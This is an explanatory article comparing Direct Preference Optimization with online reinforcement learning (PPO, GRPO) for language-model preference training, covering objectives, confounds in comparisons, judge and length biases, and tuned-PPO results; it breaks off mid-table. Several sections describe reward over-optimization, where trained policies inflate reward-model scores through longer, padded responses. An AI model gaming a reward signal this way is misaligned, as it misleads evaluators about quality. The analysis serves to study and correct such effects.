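# Direct preference optimization versus online reinforcement learning: what controlled comparisons show

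## What is compared: preference training from fixed data and online reinforcement learning

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model to produce responses that people, or a stand-in for people, judge better. Two families of methods dominate this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method of that name (DPO), which trains the model on a fixed collection of ranked responses. In online reinforcement learning, the model instead generates new responses throughout training, a reward model or a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether online methods produce better models and, if so, which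 of their differences from DPO explains this.

### From example responses to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called the *policy*.

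Both families usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model to reproduce example responses token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern. Contractors supplied example responses for an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked existing models' responses to a second dataset of 33,000 prompts, four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each with one prompt, a *chosen* response $y_c$ and a *rejected* response $y_r$.

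A pair records which response won but not by how much. To get numbers out of such data, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

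Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Nearly everyone uses this model, more for convenience than because it has been shown to describe people. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the model is not a reasonable assumption when a dataset pools the judgments of many raters, though they use it for most of their analysis.

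A reward model estimates the hidden reward. Developers typically copy the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the result on the pairs to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. The loss falls as the chosen response's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give an unusually complete account of this pipeline for TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts that researchers often use to compare training methods. They ran SFT on 116,722 human-written summaries, then trained the reward model on 92,858 pairs, reading its score off the token that marks the end of the text.

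Some tasks need no reward model. For mathematics with a known answer, or code with unit tests, a program called a verifier can check each response and return 1 or 0.

### The objective that both families share

Given a reward, preference training looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

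The expectation is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model the run started from. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the average reward must rise to offset a given increase in the divergence.

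Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since an unpenalized policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Accuracy is the larger concern in practice. A reward model is trained on only certain kinds of text, and past some point, raising its score further lowers true quality, a problem called over-optimization. A verifier mostly avoids this problem, because answer matching works equally well however far the policy has moved. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) therefore sets $\beta$ to zero throughout. A DPO run with a KL penalty and a verifier-based run without one optimize different objectives, which complicates some of the later comparisons.

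### One training step of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) illustrated PPO on a continuous control problem before it was used on language models. For a language model, one step runs roughly as follows.

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no human labels; InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 unlabelled ones.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. At every token, the training program also subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, which is how the KL penalty enters.
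3. A value function, usually another network of about the policy's size, predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. The difference between what the response obtained and what the value function predicted is the *advantage* $A_t$ of the token at position $t$.
4. An update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, within limits. The value function is trained alongside to predict better.

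The limits in step 4 come from a clipped objective. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once updates on a batch have raised its probability by 20%. Clipping also lets PPO make several updates on the same responses before generating new ones, so its data can be a few updates old, even though PPO is usually called an online method.

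### One training step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to remove the value function, a second large network that takes up memory and computation and is hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

Suppose the policy generates four responses to a mathematics problem and a verifier scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the two correct responses get an advantage of +0.5 and the two wrong ones get −0.5. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, and the clipped update proceeds as in PPO. If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

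Those numbers follow the version of GRPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which only subtracts the group's mean reward. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1 and −1. The division has a larger effect when the group is lopsided. With seven correct responses and one wrong, the wrong one's advantage goes from −0.875 to about −2.65. Prompts that the policy almost always gets right, or almost always gets wrong, therefore get more weight than their raw rewards would give them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and also a division by response length, which penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still presents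 both changes as named fixes to GRPO. Two studies that report results for "GRPO" may therefore have trained with somewhat different losses. They may also differ in group size, which *DeepSeekMath* set at 64 responses per question.

### One training step of DPO

DPO rests on the fact that the shared objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

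In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, so the formula is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and wrote the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

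The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal one gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

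This is the reward-model loss with $\beta$ times the log-ratio $h_\theta$ in place of the score. Researchers therefore call $\beta h_\theta$ DPO's *implicit reward*.

In each DPO training step, the program takes a batch of pairs from a file, computes the log-probability of both responses in each pair under the policy and under the frozen reference model, evaluates the loss and takes a gradient step. It generates no text and calls no reward model.

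Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, in one pair, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −3. The policy then makes the chosen response about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected response about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss is $-\log 0.622$, or about 0.474. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma$ of minus the margin, so this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round have a negative margin and therefore a weight above 0.5.

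Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen response is less likely than when training began. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model to show that the margin can widen while the chosen response's probability drifts down. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, and offline DPO never samples from the policy, so it does not identify them. PPO and GRPO do sample from the policy, so they would at least score those responses. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

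### Three choices that "DPO versus PPO" runs together

Ordinary DPO and PPO runs differ in where the responses come from, what labels them and the loss. If PPO performs better, the result alone does not show which difference was responsible. *DeepSeekMath* splits training methods in much the same way, into data source, reward function and algorithm.

Fixed preference datasets differ in where their responses come from. In the method Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model generates both responses in each pair. The data therefore starts out *on-policy*, meaning sampled from the policy being trained or one very close to it, but becomes less so as training changes the policy. Many developers instead reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from quite different models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing the mismatch between those responses and the model's own by first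 fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses.

Labels can come from people, a reward model, another language model or a verifier, so a method can train on new responses without new human judgments. *D2PO* (2024) notes that many methods sample responses online but use preferences that usually come from a fixed distribution, such as the SFT model's outputs. InstructGPT fits this description fairly well. Its developers collected some new comparisons on the latest policy, but most of the comparisons came from the supervised models.

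The loss can be chosen independently of the source of the labels. Lanchantin and colleagues ran both DPO and GRPO on open-ended instructions with a reward model and on mathematics with a verifier. For DPO, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each open-ended prompt, and a random correct response with a random incorrect one for each mathematics problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 first ran GRPO with rule-based rewards alone and later added preference reward models for helpfulness and safety.

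DPO can also train on responses of any age, so its variants differ in how often they refresh the model that generates the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues use $s$ for the number of training updates between refreshes. Offline DPO never refreshes the model, so $s$ is infinite. Iterative DPO refreshes it after each full round. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, the model generates 16 responses per prompt, the researchers build preference data from them and train on it, and the updated model generates the responses for the next round. Semi-online DPO refreshes the model every few updates (Lanchantin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100), and online DPO refreshes it at every update. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early online version in which the current model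 produces two responses at each step and another language model picks the better one.

| Method | Source of responses | Typical labeller | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed before training | People or a strong language model | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | Policy, refreshed after each full round | Reward model, language model or verifier | DPO |
| Semi-online DPO | Policy, refreshed every few updates | Reward model or verifier | DPO |
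| Online DPO | Policy, refreshed at every update | Reward model, language model or verifier | DPO |
| PPO | Current policy, or one a few updates old | Reward model or verifier | Clipped, with a value function as baseline |
| GRPO | Current policy, or one a few updates old | Reward model or verifier | Clipped, with the group mean as baseline |

Comparing offline DPO with online DPO, using the same labeller for both, isolates the effect of where the responses come from. Comparing online DPO with GRPO, again using the same labeller, comes close to isolating the effect of the loss. Offline DPO and PPO, the pair most people have in mind, differ in every column of the table.

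### What a fair test might hold equal

Even with those choices pinned down, two training runs can differ in other ways that affect the result. A *matched comparison* holds some of the following equal:

- Labelled pairs. DPO trains on them directly, while the online run uses them to train its reward model. An online run with a ready-made reward model also benefits from whatever labels went into that model.
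- Prompts. Online methods can train on prompts that nobody has labelled, and offline DPO cannot.
- Starting model. Both runs should begin from the same SFT checkpoint, and normally use it as the reference model too.
- Gradient steps. Offline DPO makes one or a few passes over a file, whereas an online run can go on as long as its developers keep sampling.
- KL divergence from the starting model. Giving both runs the same $\beta$ does not ensure this. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that DPO heads for the solution that the dataset and $\beta$ together imply, while reinforcement learning moves according to each new batch. One method can look better simply because it travelled further.
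- Compute. Generating responses is expensive, and PPO keeps three or four models in memory.
- Tuning effort. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, the researchers gave PPO a KL coefficient of 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 for larger reward models, after finding that those runs benefited. That is sensible practice, but it is also a search that can raise one side's score. Huang and colleagues went the other way and used one learning rate for SFT, reward model and PPO, with no sweeps.

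No study equalizes all of these, partly because of budgets and partly because some of the items conflict. With equal gradient steps, the online run uses more compute because it also has to generate text. With equal compute, the offline run gets more steps, which usually carry the policy further from its starting point. Restricting both runs to the labelled prompts removes a real advantage of online training. A study that describes its runs as matched therefore needs to specify what it matched. Swamy and colleagues use the same pairs, the same SFT checkpoint and the DPO loss for both offline and online training, which rules out the optimizer as an explanation. Lanchantin and colleagues start every run from the same Llama model, but their GRPO runs train on every response in a group, while their standard DPO runs train on only two.

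A gap that remains after such matching is puzzling because both methods start from the same preference pairs and optimize the same objective. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same solution under idealized assumptions. A reward model can lose information contained in the pairs but cannot add any, and sampling from the policy adds no new information about what people prefer.

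## Early comparisons and why they misled

DPO's reputation for beating PPO began with the May 2023 paper that introduced DPO. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on movie-review sentiment, Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, and concluded that DPO was at least as good on all of them. By March 2024, DPO models held most of the top places on a leading open leaderboard. Few of the results behind this reputation isolated the effect of the training method.

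### The tests in the original DPO paper

The sentiment test had the tightest controls. The researchers gave GPT-2-large the first two to eight tokens of a movie review and trained it to finish the review positively. An existing sentiment classifier replaced human raters. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores turned each set into six preference pairs. Because the classifier also served as the true reward, the researchers could plot each policy's exact reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. They evaluated 22 runs across all methods every 100 training steps, varying the KL target for PPO (3 to 12) and $\beta$ for DPO (0.05 to 5). DPO earned the higher reward at every KL divergence.

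DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's score directly instead of a learned reward model's. The solution to their shared objective is by definition the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and PPO with the true reward had the information needed to find it. Since DPO scored higher at the same divergence, PPO had not reached the optimum. The test therefore mainly shows how hard PPO was to run well, even though the researchers had normalized its rewards and tuned its settings beyond the library's defaults. DPO also had unusually good data, because every pair came from the model it went on to train and every label agreed with the true reward.

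For summarization, both methods started from the same GPT-J model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones from the TL;DR test set. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. On news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. Volunteers, mostly Stanford students, then compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 52% to 64%. The true range is wider because the design assigned two people to each pair of summaries.

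The dialogue test had no working PPO model. The researchers downloaded a PPO model that others had trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia base model. As a rough proxy for PPO, they used best-of-128 sampling, which generates 128 responses from the SFT model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well as this proxy or better, which is a respectable result for DPO but provides little evidence about PPO.

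### Weak PPO baselines

It is unclear where the PPO model in the summarization test came from. The SFT model came from CarperAI, the group behind trlX, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. CarperAI's finished PPO model for the same task, *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, was online by January 2023. Rafailov and colleagues do not say whether they used it or trained their own, and they list no PPO settings for the task. Public PPO runs were sometimes done loosely at the time. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a log of one run, describes training PPO on the development posts and then choosing the final model by its mean reward on the same posts.

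DPO had little tuning either, but PPO has more parts that can go wrong without a visible error. Huang and colleagues list over 20 implementation details from their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization results. One concerns dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout stays on, a token's probability changes each time the program computes it, so PPO's probability ratios do not start at 1 and its KL penalty becomes unreliable. Another concerns padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length. If the filler token is also the end-of-text token, the model may never learn to stop during SFT.

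*Back to Basics* (2024) shows how much a weak PPO run can distort a comparison. The researchers trained DPO, PPO and several simpler online methods on the same data, and gave all the online methods the same reward model. One of these methods, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several responses to a prompt and judges each against the average reward of the others, much as GRPO does. GPT-4 judged the results against the datasets' reference responses:

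| Win rate (%) | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

On Llama, DPO beats PPO by 30 points but loses by two to RLOO, which is also an online method. A comparison with PPO as the only online method would therefore suggest that DPO is far better than online training. PPO's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, so the PPO run had probably converged on very short answers. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that a better-tuned PPO beat DPO in all their experiments.

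Weak baselines mostly favoured DPO, but they can also favour online RL. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after users discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates, so an early DPO run with an ordinary learning rate would have been a poor baseline. Even within one codebase, the ranking can change with the dataset. *MA-RLHF* (2024) started both methods from the same SFT model, based on Gemma-2B, and found that DPO did worse than PPO on TL;DR but better on HH.

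### Sampling temperature

Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples according to its probabilities. In the DPO paper's summarization test, PPO's win rate fell as the temperature rose, until PPO was no better than the base GPT-J model. DPO's win rate fell much less. Testing only at high temperatures would therefore have made DPO's four-point lead look far larger.

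In the human study, raters also compared PPO at temperature 1 with the same model at temperature 0, and they preferred the temperature-1 summaries only 17% of the time. Changing the temperature therefore mattered much more than changing the training method, which produced a 58% preference. Rafailov and colleagues sensibly tried a range of temperatures and compared each method's best result. Robustness to temperature is an advantage for anyone who samples at temperature 1, but it is different from quality at the best setting.

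Sampling settings differed between papers. *Back to Basics* used temperature 0, while Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, sampled at 0.9 with a repetition penalty. Comparing win rates across papers is therefore risky even when the dataset is the same.

### GPT-4 as the judge

Most early comparisons used GPT-4 as the judge because human judgments are slow and expensive. Rafailov and colleagues tested two prompts for GPT-4 and got different winners. When the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time. When the prompt added that a good summary is concise and omits irrelevant details, it preferred DPO's 54% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

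The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones, although GPT-4 agreed with human raters on individual pairs slightly less often under that prompt (67%) than under the first (70%). Humans agreed with one another 65% of the time. A judge can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still put two closely ranked methods in the wrong order.

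The first prompt led GPT-4 to prefer longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, which in this case helped PPO. Occasionally GPT-4 erred in the opposite direction. When asked "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model gave a rambling response that included the right answer, but GPT-4 preferred the dataset's response, "11".

Judges may also favour their own outputs. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each rank the same five models, and all three produced the same order. This agreement is reassuring when models' scores are far apart, but less so when two training methods differ by four points.

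### Longer responses

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. They trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers, with labels from user votes) and RLCD (conversations, with synthetic labels). They grouped responses by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rest of the gain came from responses moving into bins of greater length.

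They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, $1 - |\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1|$, which is highest when a response is exactly $L$ tokens long. A pool of prompted OpenAI models compared the resulting responses with the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
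| Win rate over SFT: PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT: longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The non-length share may be higher on Stack partly because the SFT responses were already close to the length limit. On WebGPT, the SFT and PPO responses hardly overlapped in length, so the 2% share is based on few comparable cases. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the responses shorter, the share was 15%.

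The last row of the table suggests that the judges did not simply reward length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while PPO with the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only runs lowered their win rates to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy can reach its target length only by writing more descriptively. If so, the responses did improve, but a length target could provide almost all of what the reward model contributed to the win rate.

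The preference data explain only part of this. Labelers
preferred the longer response in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs, a modest bias. But among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing worked on Stack, where PPO then produced shorter responses than the SFT model and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO.

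DPO has the same problem. In the same three settings, Singhal and colleagues found that DPO raised mean length to 164, 248 and 68 tokens, somewhat less than PPO did. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on HH and TL;DR, where chosen responses average only about three or four tokens longer than rejected ones. The DPO models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data. DPO's implicit reward correlated little with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on responses that the trained policy generated. Over-optimization produces this kind of failure in PPO, and here it occurred without a separate reward model.

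Park and colleagues' remedy adds $\alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)$ to the margin in the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, so pairs in which the longer response won have less influence on training. At equal average length, this version improved win rates by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss itself is sensitive to length, and its modified loss shortened responses by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

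Length bias favoured whichever run produced longer responses, so its direction varied between experiments. PPO's responses were longer in Singhal and colleagues' three settings, and DPO's were much longer in *Back to Basics*.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for the bias at the evaluation stage. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with a baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to those verdicts:

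$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\Delta\mathrm{len}/s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{len}$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. After the correction, its scores ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

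After the leaderboard adjusted for length, a Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places, while an early GPT-4 rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. This fits the suspicion that some open models ranked high because their answers were verbose. The adjustment addresses only length, and it discounts extra length even where the additional detail is useful.

### One checkpoint per method

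A win rate usually describes a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training. Park and colleagues evaluated DPO throughout two epochs (full passes over the data) on HH. Win rate peaked within the first 10% of an epoch, by which time responses were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The length-regularized run improved steadily and ended with a higher win rate at less than 40% of the KL divergence. The ranking of these two runs therefore depends partly on which checkpoints are compared, and win rate alone doesn't show how far each policy moved during training.

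The original DPO paper avoided this problem in its sentiment test by plotting the whole curve of reward against KL divergence. For its summarization test, it reported win rates without KL divergences, as most later comparisons did. Length cannot substitute for KL divergence, since Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between them.

Comparing each method's best checkpoint favors DPO, which often peaks early, while training both for equally long favors PPO. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still had to make this choice. On summarization, it trained PPO on 300,000 samples but reported DPO's score after 100,000, because DPO got worse with longer training. This is a fair way to present a baseline, but it does not match the methods on training length or KL divergence.

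### Leaderboards that compare whole recipes

*Zephyr* (2023) did much to popularize DPO. Its seven-billion-parameter model outscored Llama-2-Chat-70B, which Meta had trained partly with PPO, on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4. The two models differed in size, base model, SFT data, source of preference labels and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the higher score. The paper also warned that GPT-4 favours verbose models and models trained on its own outputs, and Zephyr was trained on AI feedback.

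In March 2024, Park and colleagues found that nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had been trained with DPO. That count is hard to interpret without knowing the share of DPO models lower on the leaderboard. Many open-model developers used DPO because it took relatively little compute and was easy to run, so DPO models would have filled the top places even if the method were no better than PPO.

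Xu and colleagues pointed to the opposite pattern among commercial products, where ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. This is no better as evidence for PPO, since their developers also had private data and far larger budgets. Lambert considers the choice among DPO-style algorithms much less important than the starting model and the data, and leaderboards do not control for either.

Later evaluations have removed some of these problems. Comparisons on mathematics, such as those Lanchantin and colleagues ran in 2025, score solutions with an answer-matching program, which avoids the judge and its bias toward long responses. Answer format and random seed can still affect the scores. For open-ended chat, length control removes the best-known bias but leaves the others. Better benchmarks cannot fix an untuned baseline or an unequal KL divergence, because those problems arise in the training runs.

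## Tuned PPO against DPO on dialogue, safety and code

In 2024, Xu and colleagues asked whether DPO was truly better than PPO or PPO had done poorly in academic studies because it was badly implemented. They first tuned PPO, then compared it with DPO on two dialogue datasets and two sets of competitive programming problems, using Llama and Code Llama models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

### Three changes to PPO

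The programming problems came from APPS, which has introductory, interview and competition levels, and from the harder CodeContests. Both include tests for each problem. On APPS, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so PPO needed no reward model. The usual score for these problems is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs is correct.

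Xu and colleagues started with a plain PPO run using 64 responses per batch, then added three changes cumulatively. The HH column below shows the scores that a separate OpenAssistant reward model gave to responses on Anthropic's HH dialogue data.

| | HH score | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS interview, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
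| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a program earns a reward of 10 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If one program in ten passes and the value function predicts a reward of 1 for all of them, the advantages are +9 for passing programs and −1 for failing ones. Normalization changes these to +3 and about −0.33. If half the programs pass and the value function predicts 5, normalization changes the advantages from ±5 to ±1. Without this step, the strength of an update depends on the scale of the reward and on how many programs pass.

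Large batches, here 512 responses, make each update less noisy. If 2% of a model's programs are correct, a batch of 64 contains about one correct program on average, and more than a quarter of those batches contain none, whereas a batch of 512 contains about ten on average.

The last change gradually moves the reference model's weights toward the policy's with an exponential moving average. The KL penalty then limits how quickly the policy changes, but no longer ties it to the original SFT model. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a fixed reference would hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks.

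Xu and colleagues credit batch size with the largest benefit, and their slides show a rise of about ten points on APPS when batches grow from 64 to 512. In the table above, however, normalization added 20 points on introductory problems and batch size added only four. Each row includes the changes from earlier rows, so the table cannot show the effect of any change by itself.

PPO needed the tuning to beat DPO on code but not on dialogue. On introductory APPS problems, baseline PPO scored 18.0%, while iterative DPO scored 34.2% with the same 34-billion-parameter model. On HH, baseline PPO already scored 0.706 against DPO's 0.611, and all three changes together added only 0.012.

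Xu and colleagues ran a smaller hyperparameter search for DPO than for PPO. They swept DPO's batch size and tried three values of $\beta$ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), and its HH score varied only from 0.597 to 0.611. They report a single learning rate, $10^{-6}$.

### Dialogue: a modest lead for PPO

For the HH comparison, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 170,000 comparisons. They then used GPT-4 to compare responses to 100 test queries, presenting each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

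| | PPO preferred | Tie | DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO, GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against DPO, people | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO against iterative DPO, GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO against iterative DPO, people | 38 | 29 | 33 |

GPT-4's 42 to 30 preference is weak evidence alone. If the two models were equally good, 72 decided comparisons would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The human verdicts, from four raters per pair, lean the same way and make chance a less likely explanation, but GPT-4 and the raters agreed on only about 60% of pairs. Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 simply which response was more helpful, with no safeguard against the length bias that had affected earlier comparisons.

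The OpenAssistant scores differ more clearly between methods, at 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. Iterative DPO, which used a reward model as the labeller, closed about three-fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. These scores may overstate PPO's advantage somewhat, because PPO directly optimizes one reward model's score and the OpenAssistant reward model may share that model's biases.

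When Xu and colleagues narrowed the preference data to the "helpful-base" part of HH, PPO's score fell to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544, barely above the SFT model's 0.532.

### Safety: DPO caught up on harm but not on helpfulness

SafeRLHF contains over 30,000 pairs of responses, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the labels into one preference per pair, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They began with a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They scored the results with two evaluation models that were released with SafeRLHF and not used in training.

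Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, a model released by SafeRLHF's developers. Lower harm scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
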